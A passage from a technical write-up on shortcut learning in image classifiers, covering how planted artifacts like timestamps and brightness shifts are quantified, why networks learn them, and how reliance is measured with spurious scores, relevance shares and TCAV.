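When there are more than two classes, each usually has its own version of the cue. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* describes a dataset with ten classes in which every training image has a coloured border 4 pixels wide. The border has the class's own colour with probability ρ, and otherwise one of the nine wrong colours at random. For any one colour,

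$$p=\rho,\qquad q=\frac{1-\rho}{K-1}$$

where K is the number of classes. At ρ = 95% and K = 10, q is 0.56% and the likelihood ratio is 171, compared with 19 for two classes at the same agreement. The point at which the cue becomes useless also moves, from 50% with two classes to 10% with ten. An agreement of 50% means no shortcut at all in a balanced two-class dataset, but in a ten-class dataset it means that each colour is nine times as common in its own class as in any other.

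The match rate also depends on how a program picks the colours that aren't meant to match. If it draws from all ten colours instead of the nine wrong ones, some will match by chance, and a nominal 95% becomes 95.5%.

Converting ρ back to p and q requires more information, because different pairs of p and q can give the same ρ. For two classes of equal size, the agreement is 98% when p = 98% and q = 2%, and also when p = 96% and q = 0. The second dataset is one-sided, meaning the artifact never appears on the wrong class, so a classifier trained on it has no example where trusting the artifact leads to a mistake.

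Agreement is particularly unhelpful for rare artifacts. ISIC2019 would have a ρ of 82.1% without any timestamps, because every unstamped mole counts as agreeing. Adding timestamps raises ρ only to 82.3%, which might look like a fairly strong shortcut. For a one-sided dataset, it is better to report p and the number of altered images.

### Experiments that vary only the proportion

The formulas describe only the data. To find out how a classifier's reliance on the artifact depends on p, researchers train a series of models on datasets that differ only in the number of altered images.

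Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to between 0 and 5,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (items of clothing), and to between 0 and 1,000 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). The smallest nonzero number was one image. All altered images came from one class, so the design was one-sided. Some patterns were small, such as a square in a corner, and others were random noise across the whole image. The researchers trained five networks with different random seeds for each setting.

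They then added the pattern to test images and measured the share for which the network's probability for the biased class rose by more than 0.1. For the strongest noise pattern, this share was significantly higher with three altered training images than with none, on all three datasets and for both classes they tried. Each dataset has ten classes of roughly 5,000 or 6,000 images, so three images correspond to a p of about 0.05%, a twentieth of the 1% in the timestamp dataset.

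But a rise of 0.1 may not change the network's answer. A probability that goes from 2% to 13% counts towards the score, but the network may still label the image correctly. Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy after adding the pattern to every test image outside the biased class. The pattern somewhat lowered accuracy even for networks that had never seen it in training, especially with strong noise. Accuracy began to fall further when around 10 to 100 training images were altered. They describe this as 0.001% to 0.01% of the training data, but by their own counts it is about 0.02% to 0.2%.

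So a handful of altered images was enough to shift the probabilities, but it took tens to lower accuracy much. On ordinary test images, accuracy barely changed, staying between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the CIFAR-10 networks, with 0 to 1,000 altered images.

These were artificial patterns, identical in every altered image. For a more natural cue, Yang and colleagues used NICO++, a collection of photographs labelled both by object and by setting, such as autumn or water. They removed one setting from the training data, then put back a few photographs of a single class in that setting. They then tested whether the network mislabelled other objects in that setting as that class, for example bears in autumn as aeroplanes. In five of nine trials, ten photographs in a training set of at most about 39,000 images were enough to cause a significant increase in such errors. Ten were not enough in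 the other four trials, which suggests that the number of images alone doesn't decide whether a network learns a cue. Autumn scenes also vary far more from picture to picture than a fixed noise pattern does.

More recently, Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, used 17 values of p from 0% to 100%. They took the dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10, put a coloured square in the lower right corner of a proportion p of the dog images, and trained a small network from scratch for each value. They tested each network on dogs without the square and on ships with it.

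Accuracy fell on both groups as p rose. The networks soon began to classify ships with the square as dogs, but they continued to recognise dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had one.

The probabilities for a one-sided design fit this pattern well. In training, an image with the square is always a dog, whatever p is. With three classes of equal size, an image without the square has a 32% chance of being a dog at p = 5%, 20% at p = 50%, and 2.4% at p = 95%. A missing square is strong evidence against "dog" only near the top of this range, where the networks also began to fail on ordinary dogs. Bacha and George's result doesn't prove that this caused the failure, because at p = 95% the network also has very few clean dogs to learn from, which could have the same effect.

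Either way, a researcher who tests only for missing artifacts would conclude that the shortcut appears at a very high p, while one who inserts the artifact into other classes would find it at a much lower p. The threshold from a proportion sweep therefore depends on the test used. Both sweeps were also one-sided and used small images and mostly simple artifacts that look the same every time. They are good evidence that a p of 1% can be enough, but they don't show what p a network would need to learn a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion.

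### Comparing the strength of two artifacts

Pahde and colleagues chose the proportions of 1% for the timestamp and 20% for the brightness shift in advance, for two different datasets, so the gap between them doesn't show that brightness is a weaker cue. The datasets differ in the number and size of their classes, in how hard those classes are to recognise without the artifact, and in training length, with 150 passes through the data for ISIC2019 and 100 for Bone Age. In later datasets, they used 10% for both a timestamp and a brightness shift, again with each artifact in a different dataset.

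The limited evidence from comparisons on equal terms suggests, if anything, the opposite. Yang and colleagues found that networks generally learned noise spread over the whole image more readily than small local patterns. But this finding may not apply to brightness, because a moderate increase in brightness resembles a normal difference in exposure, whereas a fixed noise pattern is unlike anything in an ordinary photograph.

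To find out which cue is stronger, a researcher would plant both in the same class of the same host dataset. For melanomas in ISIC2019, the sweep could run as follows.

1. Split the data once and shuffle the list of about 3,618 training melanomas.
2. Choose values of p that rise by a roughly constant factor, since much of the change may happen at very low proportions. With 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%, the numbers of altered images are about 4, 11, 36, 109, 362, 1,085 and 3,618.
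3. At each value, make one training set with timestamps and another with brightened images, using the same files for both.
4. Train the same network on each set with the same schedule, and train a control model on the unaltered images.
5. Repeat everything with several random seeds and a new shuffle each time, because with only four altered images the result may depend on which four they are.
6. Insert each artifact into the test images of other lesions, and record how many more of them the network then labels as melanoma than the control model does.

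Training five times on each of the seven timestamp sets, the seven brightness sets and the control takes 75 runs. Plotting reliance against p then gives one curve for each cue. If the timestamp curve reaches a given level at 1% and the brightness curve reaches it at 10%, the network needed ten times as many examples to rely on brightness to that extent. The curves might also cross, in which case the stronger cue depends on p.

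Even then, the comparison would hold only for one timestamp and one brightness shift. A larger stamp or a stronger shift would move the curves, so the sweep should include at least two stamp sizes and two brightness shifts.

A second sweep could hold p at 10% and raise q, which would lower the timestamp's reliability without changing its frequency among melanomas. Every training set would contain the same 362 stamped melanomas, but the timestamp's reliability would fall from 100% at q = 0 to 96% at q = 0.1%, 68% at q = 1% and 50% at q = 2.2%.

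It is also unclear whether reliance on the shortcut depends on the number of altered images or on their share of the class. Yang and colleagues varied the number and Bacha and George varied the share, but the two rise together in a dataset of fixed size. A researcher could separate them by repeating part of the sweep on a random quarter of ISIC2019, where 36 stamps are 4% of the melanomas instead of 1%. If reliance matched the full dataset's result at 1%, it would depend on the number, and if it matched the result at 4%, it would depend on the share. The smaller dataset would need its own control model, because a network trained on fewer photographs will also be worse at recognising the lesions themselves.

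## Why a classifier learns the artifact

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its probabilities move away from the labels. A logistic classifier adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. It is the easiest classifier in which to see how training gives weight to an artifact, because an exact formula shows how much each image raises or lowers each weight.

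### The push on the artifact's weight

Suppose the classifier has to decide whether a lesion is a melanoma. One input, a, is 1 if the image has a timestamp and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight on that input. The score is z = b + r + wa, where b is a constant and r is whatever the other inputs contribute. The probability of melanoma is then

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The label y is 1 for a melanoma and 0 for any other lesion. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log s for a melanoma and −log(1 − s) for another lesion. In both cases the loss changes with the score at the rate s − y, and the score changes with w at the rate a. Averaging over N images gives the gradient

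$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i\,(s_i-y_i)$$

Each training step moves w against the gradient. Images without a timestamp have a = 0 and contribute nothing to the gradient. In a one-sided design, every stamped image is a melanoma and contributes s − 1, which is negative because s is always below 1. Every stamped image therefore increases w, and no image decreases it. The increases shrink as s approaches 1 but never reach zero, so w keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time, until training ends.

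The other thing that can stop it is a penalty on large weights. The common version, weight decay, adds λw²/2 to the loss, and w then settles where the penalty balances the remaining push:

$$\lambda w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{stamped}}(1-s_i)$$

A softmax classifier, which gives a probability for each of several classes, has a weight on the timestamp for each class, and the same gradient formula applies to each weight. Training on stamped melanomas raises the weight for melanoma and lowers the others.

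If the off-class rate q is above zero, some stamped images have y = 0 and push w down. The pushes cancel when the average probability over all stamped images equals the share of them that are melanomas. With 45 stamped melanomas and 21 other stamped lesions, that is 68%. If the timestamp is the only input, the best weight is the difference between the log-odds of melanoma with and without a timestamp:

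$$w^*=\log\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

This is about 2.3 at p = 1% and q = 0.1%, and it goes to infinity as q goes to zero. However, a deep network may exceed the limit, because with millions of weights it can memorise the 21 exceptions, or recognise them by their lesions, and keep increasing the timestamp's effect on all other images.

### A noisy lesion feature and a rare timestamp

Now suppose the classifier is trained on 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 moles and can use a medically relevant lesion feature, such as an irregular border. The lesion feature is +1 or −1 and indicates the right class 80% of the time. Ten of the melanomas have a timestamp, and the lesion feature is right for eight of those ten. All weights start at zero, and each step changes them by the full gradient.

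At the first step, the push on the lesion weight, v, is 0.30, which is 120 times the push of 0.0025 on the timestamp weight. The lesion weight therefore settles quickly at the value that makes the probability 80%, while the timestamp weight rises slowly.

| Training steps | Lesion weight v | Timestamp weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| 1,300 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 10,000 | 1.39 | 3.7 |
| 20,000 | 1.39 | 4.5 |

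After about 1,300 steps, w overtakes v. From then on, the classifier labels a stamped mole as a melanoma even if its border is perfectly regular. It gets two more of the 2,000 training images right, the two stamped melanomas with misleading borders, and its accuracy on images without timestamps doesn't change.

Weight decay affects the timestamp weight far more than the lesion weight, because only ten images counteract the penalty on the timestamp weight. At λ = 0.001, the timestamp weight stops near 0.95, too low to outweigh the lesion feature, and v barely changes. At λ = 0.0001, the timestamp weight stops near 2.7, which is high enough to outweigh the lesion feature.

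A classifier also learns a larger signal faster. If a timestamp set its input to 10 instead of 1, each stamped image would change the weight ten times as much, and each unit of weight would add ten times as much to the score, so the timestamp's effect on the score would at first grow a hundred times as fast. It would then outweigh the lesion feature within ten steps. In a deep network, the layers compute these inputs from pixels, and some cues are much easier to compute than others.

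### Why deep networks favour easy cues

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes with it, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. A linear feature needs one threshold. A five-slab feature needs four, because the classes alternate across five bands. Their dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and any one of the 50 was enough for perfect accuracy.

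To find out which features the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled some of them across test images and measured AUC, a ranking score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the linear feature reduced AUC to 0.5. Shuffling all 49 complex features left it at 1.0, so the networks did not use them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the linear one.

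Image networks also relied on the simpler cue. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car for one class, and a 1 above a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell cars from trucks by the photographs. Small networks preferred the simple cue even when it was less accurate. Given a linear feature that allowed 95% accuracy and seven-slab features, in which the classes alternate across seven bands of values, that allowed 100%, they used only the linear one and scored about 95%.

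Shah and colleagues also proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, the weights on a linear feature grow while those on a three-slab feature stay close to their starting values. This is probably because a three-slab feature is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other, so the early gradients on its weights cancel, while those for the linear feature add up. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and they offer a rigorous one, also for one hidden layer. It is not known how many straight pieces are needed to recognise a melanoma.

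Simplicity can explain why a network learns an easy cue first, but not why it fails to add harder ones later. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) explains this by the factor s − y in the gradient above. The factor's magnitude is 0.5 at the start of training, but falls to 0.01 for an image once an easy cue raises the probability of its correct class to 99%. That image then contributes almost nothing to learning a harder cue it also contains, however useful that cue would be in other images.

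The neural tangent kernel approximation treats a very wide network as linear in its weights. Under this approximation, when two features occur in the same images, strengthening the stronger one provably reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

A test on Colored MNIST had two classes, digits 0–4 and 5–9. Colour matched the label for 90% of the images in one training set and 80% in the other, but for only 10% in the test set. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test set. The researchers then replaced weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's output scores, which prevents easy images from reaching extreme probabilities. Accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The penalised network still used colour but had also learned the shapes, as one would expect if the ordinary network's gradient had become too small for it to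 learn them.

Two details weaken this evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the settings with access to the test data. A quarter of the labels were also deliberately wrong, so shape could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour was therefore the better predictor in training, and presumably also easier to learn.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, criticise the notion of feature strength in *Gradient Starvation* for mixing predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) with availability (how easily a network can extract it). In their synthetic data, each can vary separately. Moving the class averages apart raises predictivity, and multiplying the feature by a constant raises availability. They then compared each network's reliance on a feature with that of the statistically best classifier.

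When the core feature was 90% predictive, networks could still prefer a less predictive shortcut if it was available enough. For instance, when the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, deeper networks preferred it more strongly. In an image version, each feature set the colour of a shape, a circle or a square, and a ResNet18, a common 18-layer network, relied more on the shortcut when the shortcut's shape was larger.

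The theory covers wide two-layer networks and depends on several approximations. It predicts that a network with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero, will be more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. At 90% predictivity μ is 1.28, and at 85% it is 1.04, so the network would be more sensitive to the less reliable feature if that feature were more than about 1.24 times as available. The theory predicts no such preference in a purely linear network. This is compatible with the timestamp example because signal size there changed how fast the weight grew, while the theory describes the end of training.

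These papers disagree most about what happens to the less favored cue. Shah and colleagues found that classifiers ignored it completely, and searching over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. Pezeshki and colleagues could get classifiers to use it by changing the loss. Hermann and colleagues found that classifiers preferred one cue over the other to varying degrees. Separating predictivity from availability is the most useful of these ideas for planted artifacts, because p and q set the artifact's predictivity, while its size and contrast set its availability. But *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rose when the shortcut agreed with the label more often, so the two may not be fully independent.

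All three accounts also rely on cues that appear in every image. With p = 1%, only 36 of ISIC2019's roughly 3,618 training melanomas have a timestamp. Those 36 may stop pushing the lesion weights, but the other 3,582 still do, so there is little reason to expect the timestamp to replace the lesion. The network would more likely learn both, with the timestamp outweighing the lesion in stamped images. Starvation can even hinder learning of the artifact. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which coined the term, described frequent features starving rarer ones. In the worked example, learning the lesion feature cut the push on the timestamp weight from 0.0025 to about 0.0016.

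### When several cues predict the label equally well

A network can favour one cue over another even when both predict the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested this in *What shapes feature representations?* with pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks' latent activations encoded colour much more clearly than shape. When shape and texture both predicted it perfectly, the activations encoded shape more clearly than texture. The order was the same in AlexNet, an older image network, and in the deeper ResNet-50.

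The same order held for how easily the researchers could read the features from the untrained networks, using a simple linear classifier trained on the activations. So random starting weights already make some cues easier to use, and a test that takes little compute may indicate, before training, which cue a network will learn to use.

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen tested which feature a network uses, not just which it encodes. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros instead of images. A difficult feature, which required a nonlinear computation, predicted the correct label 90% of the time. The network preferred an easy linear feature even when that feature did so only 80% of the time.

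Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on simple drawings in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all identified the class. They tested each network on every combination of these cues and recorded which cue its answers followed. The answers of a fully connected network and a vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole image, followed colour almost 100% of the time and matched the other cues only by chance. A ResNet20 also relied mostly on colour but made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied mostly on scale.

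They explain the order by how complicated each cue is to compute. As a rough measure, they looked for the smallest ResNet20 variant that could learn to classify by each cue:

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

Earlier theory holds that random weights produce a function f with a probability of at most about

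$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. If so, far more settings of the weights classify by colour than by orientation, and training is more likely to end in one of them. In support of this, Scimeca and colleagues took networks that relied on shape, scale or orientation, disturbed their weights and retrained them. With large enough disturbances, they ended up relying on colour. The ranking rests on only four cues, however, and the parameter count is a stand-in for a quantity that nobody can compute.

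### A small timestamp and a brighter image

Both artifacts look simple by these standards. One weighted sum of pixels can detect a fixed timestamp, and the average of all pixels can detect a brightness shift. Recognising a melanoma surely takes more than that. If either artifact were in every image of the biased class, these experiments suggest that a network would rely on it rather than the lesion.

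It is harder to say whether the brightness shift or the timestamp is more available. The circles and squares suggest that area matters, and a brightness shift covers all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, while the strokes of a timestamp might cover 300. But contrast matters too. For a weighted sum of pixels, the relevant size is the square root of the summed squared changes. Raising every pixel by 20 gives about 4,480, and raising 300 pixels by 150 gives about 2,600. The brightness shift is therefore only about 1.7 times as large on this measure, although it covers about 167 times as many pixels.

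Ordinary variation in brightness makes a brightness shift a less reliable cue. If the average brightness of untouched X-rays had a standard deviation of 30, a shift of 20 would leave most brightened images within the normal range. Colour won in the preference experiments partly because each drawing was either red or green, with no overlap between the two. A timestamp has the same advantage because it is either present or absent. Ranking the timestamp against the brightness shift would still be a guess without the paired sweep described earlier.

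Other research describes cues by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies, which vary gradually, to high frequencies, which carry edges and fine detail. Adding a constant to every pixel changes only the zero-frequency component, unless pixel values are clipped, while the sharp strokes of a timestamp spread over many frequencies, including high ones. In regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class, networks tend to fit low frequencies first. If the same were true of classification, networks would tend to learn a brightness change before a timestamp.

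Image classifiers don't seem to always learn low frequencies first. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) made four synthetic datasets, each with one class confined to a single frequency band, and trained a ResNet18 on each. The network learned that class first every time, even when it contained only the highest frequencies. The order depended on how distinctive the band was, so a network could learn a timestamp as readily as a brightness shift.

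The researchers then looked for frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet18 recognised 96% of zebras. When they kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for zebras, the network still recognised 80% of them, but it also labelled 12% of the other images as zebras. The shortcut was probably the stripes. No one had planted it, and it would be hard to find by looking for a mark in the corner.

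### What changes the outcome

**Difficulty of the real task.** Suppose the lesion feature in the worked example were right 99% of the time instead of 80%. Once the classifier had learned it, the initial gradient on the timestamp weight would be about 16 times smaller, because most stamped melanomas would already have a high probability. A classifier should therefore learn a rare artifact more slowly when the real task is easy. For a similar reason, Wang and colleagues conjectured that datasets with more classes would lead to more shortcuts.

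**Architecture.** Changing the network may change the shortcut rather than remove it. In the 2023 frequency experiments, a ResNet50 relied much less than the ResNet18 on the zebra frequencies but more on a small set for airliners. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. It also showed that a network with a shortcut can still be influenced by the rest of the image. A ResNet18 recognised 66% of ordinary window-screen images but 94% of those reduced to the shortcut frequencies, so the other frequencies were making recognition worse.

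The compact transformer CCT had the most shortcuts of the models tested but also used other information. It scored 57.7% on images with added noise, blur or similar damage, while a ResNet50 about as accurate on ordinary images scored 48.9%. These shortcuts were mostly textures, which survive such damage. They hurt accuracy on cartoons and paintings, which lack those textures. A network that relies on a timestamp could likewise have learned a good deal about lesions.

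**Augmentation.** Randomly altering the training images can weaken one shortcut and strengthen another. In the 2023 experiments, a method called AutoAugment reduced the recognition rate using only the zebra frequencies from 80% to 26%. Another method, AugMix, reduced it to 16% but raised the corresponding rate for container ships from 54% to 88%. For planted artifacts, the effect should depend on whether the augmentation alters the cue. For example, random brightness changes alter a brightness shift, and random crops can remove a timestamp.

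Most medical classifiers start from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, but there is little evidence on how this affects which features they come to rely on. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to recognise birds against land or water, and found that shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks rely more on the bird. The same happened in networks pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining didn't remove the influence of availability. It could still change which feature a network prefers, by making either lesion textures or printed characters easier to extract. A sensible first check would be to test how well both features can be read from the pretrained network before fine-tuning, as Hermann and Lampinen did with untrained networks.

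A network may start to rely on a rare cue long after it has learned the main task, as it did with the timestamp in the worked example. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that, in Waterbirds, its availability measure picked out a shortcut that the network learned faster than the true label but could not detect one that the network learned later. Saving the network at intervals and testing each copy on images with and without the timestamp would show when the reliance begins, and whether stopping at the best validation score comes before or after that point.

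## Measuring whether a trained model relies on the artifact

To test whether a trained classifier relies on a timestamp, a researcher runs the classifier on the same test images without the timestamp and then with it, and counts how many predictions change to the biased class. The timestamp must have caused every change, but the network may not have learned to use it as a cue. Checking whether it did requires a control model.

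### Counting the answers that change

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, express the count as a spurious score. If ŷ(x) is the model's answer for a clean image x, x′ is the same image with the artifact, and b is the biased class, the score is

$$S=P\big(\hat y(x')=b\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq b\big)$$

The condition leaves out images that the model already assigns to the biased class, since the artifact can't move them there. Suppose a model labels 200 of 1,000 clean test images as melanoma and 800 as something else. If the timestamp changes 600 of those 800 answers to melanoma, S is 0.75. Another 40 answers that change from one benign label to another don't count towards S, although they may lower accuracy.

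Adebayo and colleagues tested three artifacts: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of them, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three and for every class. Clear cases like these are useful for testing explanation methods. But a sweep over p will produce many models with scores in between, so for a sweep it is better to report the score itself.

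The test uses only the model's answers, so it also works on a model whose inner layers are inaccessible. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to decide whether a traffic scene contained a car, then examined only its answers. They used a second, more transparent network to find small patches that contained no car, such as a trash can or a curb, but that this second network had counted as evidence for "car". They pasted each patch back into its original picture at all 198 positions of an 11 × 18 grid and counted how often the ResNet-50's answer became wrong.

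A network trained on stamps in the bottom right corner may not respond to a stamp anywhere else, so a researcher should test the original position first. Testing other positions then shows whether the network learned to detect the stamp in general or only in that corner.

### Accuracy with and without the artifact

Pahde and colleagues measured accuracy on the clean and artifact test sets. They used three convolutional networks, with designs from 2014 to 2019, and pretrained all of them on ImageNet. These are the results before any attempt to correct the networks:

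| Network | ISIC2019, clean | ISIC2019, timestamp | Bone Age, clean | Bone Age, brightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| ResNet18 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

Every network lost between 28 and 54 percentage points. The standard errors are all about 0.01, so the choice of test images can't explain losses this large. But sampling about 2,533 or 1,261 test images would alone produce standard errors of that size, so they probably don't include the variation between training runs. Another VGG16 trained with a different random seed might lose noticeably more or less.

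An accuracy of 0.28 is also closer to the worst case than it looks. If the timestamp made a network answer "melanoma" every time, the network would still be right about the melanomas, which make up 17.9% of ISIC2019. The floor is therefore about 0.18, and the drop can be expressed as a share of the largest possible drop:

$$D=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{artifact}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-\pi}$$

Here A is accuracy and π is the biased class's share of the images. D is about 0.84 (0.54/0.64) for VGG16, 0.45 for ResNet18 and 0.46 for EfficientNet-B0.

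D can be read as an estimate of the share of images on which the timestamp decides the answer. Suppose the timestamp makes the network answer "melanoma" on a share m of the images, whatever they show, and has no effect on the rest. Accuracy on the artifact test set is then (1 − m)A_clean + mπ, and solving for m gives D. VGG16's accuracy is what we would expect if the timestamp decided the answer on 84% of the images. Real networks are unlikely to behave so evenly, because the timestamp can more easily change the answer on an image with two nearly equal class scores. The formula also assumes that every changed answer became "melanoma", which accuracy alone can't confirm. With those reservations, VGG16 would be close to Adebayo and colleagues' cut-off of 0.85, and the other two networks would be neither "spurious" nor "normal".

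For Bone Age, the floor depends on the unreported size of the biased age bin. If the bin held a fifth of the images, D would be 0.48 for VGG16, 0.50 for ResNet18 and 0.56 for EfficientNet-B0. If it held two fifths, the same accuracies would give 0.74, 0.78 and 0.85. Comparing the raw drops on the two datasets therefore does not establish that the networks relied less on brightness than on the timestamp.

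### Two measures of what happens inside the network

The first internal measure is the relevance share, the part of an attribution map that falls on the artifact. If layer-wise relevance propagation gives pixel i the relevance R_i, and M is the set of pixels in the artifact's mask, the share is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in M}R_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

When a method also produces negative values, as some do, a paper should state whether it uses absolute values or only the positive ones. The map also has to be computed for the right output. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing it on images that contain the artifact, for the class that the artifact accompanied in training.

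On the timestamped ISIC2019 images, Pahde and colleagues found that the timestamp received 62% of the relevance for VGG16, 30% for ResNet18 and 55% for EfficientNet-B0. If a timestamp's strokes covered 300 of 50,176 pixels, an evenly spread map would put 0.6% of its relevance on them, so even ResNet18's 30% is a strong concentration.

Bacha and George use a related measure for their maps, which highlight influential pixels in training images. They take the top 10% of pixels and calculate what fraction lies inside the planted square. The two measures aren't interchangeable. In a 224 × 224 image, the top 10% is about 5,018 pixels, so a 300-pixel timestamp could make up at most 6% of them, even if all 300 ranked among them.

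The other internal measure is the TCAV score, short for testing with concept activation vectors. It requires a layer of the network and a direction h among that layer's latent activations that stands for the artifact. Let a(x) be the activations for an image and g the rest of the network, which turns them into a class score. The sensitivity for that image is

$$s(x)=\nabla g(a(x))\cdot h$$

The gradient ∇g gives the change in the class score for a tiny increase in each activation, so s(x) is positive if a small step in the artifact's direction would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of images containing the artifact for which this is true:

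$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{\text{number of images with } s(x)>0}{\text{number of images}}$$

A value of 0.5 means that the step raises the class score for half of the images and lowers it for the other half, so the artifact has no consistent effect. Near 1, the step almost always raises the class score, and near 0 it almost always lowers it. Pahde and colleagues report the distance from 0.5, which ranges from 0 to 0.5.

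With a planted artifact, h can come directly from each image pair:

$$h=a(x')-a(x)$$

Suppose a layer has two units, and adding the timestamp changes their activations from (2, 1) to (3, 3). The change, h, is (1, 2). If the gradient is (0.5, −0.1), the sensitivity is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the image counts as positive. If researchers don't have each image both with and without the timestamp, they have to estimate h from separate groups of images, which introduces more errors.

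### When the measures disagree

On ISIC2019, VGG16 lost the most accuracy and had the highest relevance share, but its TCAV score was only 0.14 away from 0.5. EfficientNet-B0 lost much less accuracy, yet its score was 0.39 away from 0.5. Both figures have a standard error of 0.02, so the difference isn't sampling noise. Ranking the two networks by TCAV distance therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by accuracy lost. On Bone Age the two orders match, since EfficientNet-B0 lost more accuracy and had the larger TCAV distance (0.46, against 0.29 for VGG16).

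Models with similar accuracy losses can have very different relevance shares. On ISIC2019, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 lost almost the same amount of accuracy, 0.30 and 0.32, but the relevance share was 0.30 for one and 0.55 for the other.

There are several possible reasons for the TCAV result:

- TCAV counts signs and ignores sizes. If a timestamp raised the melanoma score enormously on 64% of images and lowered it slightly on the rest, the distance would be 0.14. If it raised the score by a trivial amount on 89% of images, the distance would be 0.39.
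- The layers differ. Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG16 after the eleventh of its thirteen convolutional layers and the other two networks after their last one, and presumably measured TCAV at the same places. More of VGG16's computation then lies between the measurement and the answer.
- The gradient describes only a tiny step, while a real timestamp changes the activations by the whole of h. If g curves in between, the score can rise overall even though the gradient points down.
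- A class wins by having the highest score, so a timestamp can also produce the answer "melanoma" by lowering the scores of the other classes. TCAV for the melanoma score alone would miss this.

The published figures don't show which of these is responsible, but a researcher with access to the models could find out by calculating g(a(x) + h) − g(a(x)) for each image. Because h is the full difference between the two versions, this equals f(x′) − f(x), the true effect of the timestamp on the class score. The gradient would be responsible if the sign of this effect often differed from that of s(x), and the counting would be responsible if the signs agreed but the sizes varied widely.

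Until someone does this, changes in the model's answers are better evidence of reliance than internal measures such as TCAV. Those measures are supposed to explain the changes, so a low TCAV score can't outweigh a drop from 0.82 to 0.28.

### A check where the model has to use the feature

A measure of reliance should be high for a feature that the model must be using. The synthetic FunnyBirds dataset can be used to test this, because a network can classify its birds well only by using the beak or wing that defines each class.

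Pahde and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for these parts at the last convolutional layer of each network. With directions found by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 both reached the maximum distance of 0.5. With directions taken from linear classifiers trained to separate the two groups, the distance was smaller, so TCAV understated a reliance that was known to exist. Sensitivity maps suggest that noise was the cause. For some birds with a particular wing, VGG16's map was positive on the wing, but negative noise elsewhere made the total negative.

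ResNet18's distance of 0.5 with every kind of direction may be the least informative result, even though it looks like the best. Its sensitivity was positive at all 7 × 7 positions in the layer, not only on the defining part. In the standard ResNet18, only an average over positions and a linear layer follow the last convolutional block. If Pahde and colleagues measured at the end of that block, the gradient for a class was the same for every image. A fixed direction h then gives every image the same sensitivity, so the TCAV score must be 0 or 1, and the distance is 0.5 for almost any h, including a random one. Using a separate h for each image pair, as in the timestamp experiment, avoids this problem.

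The check also only detects measures that miss real reliance. A measure that returned 0.5 for every model and feature would pass. Detecting that failure requires testing the measure on a model that doesn't use the feature.

### Control models and the main false alarm

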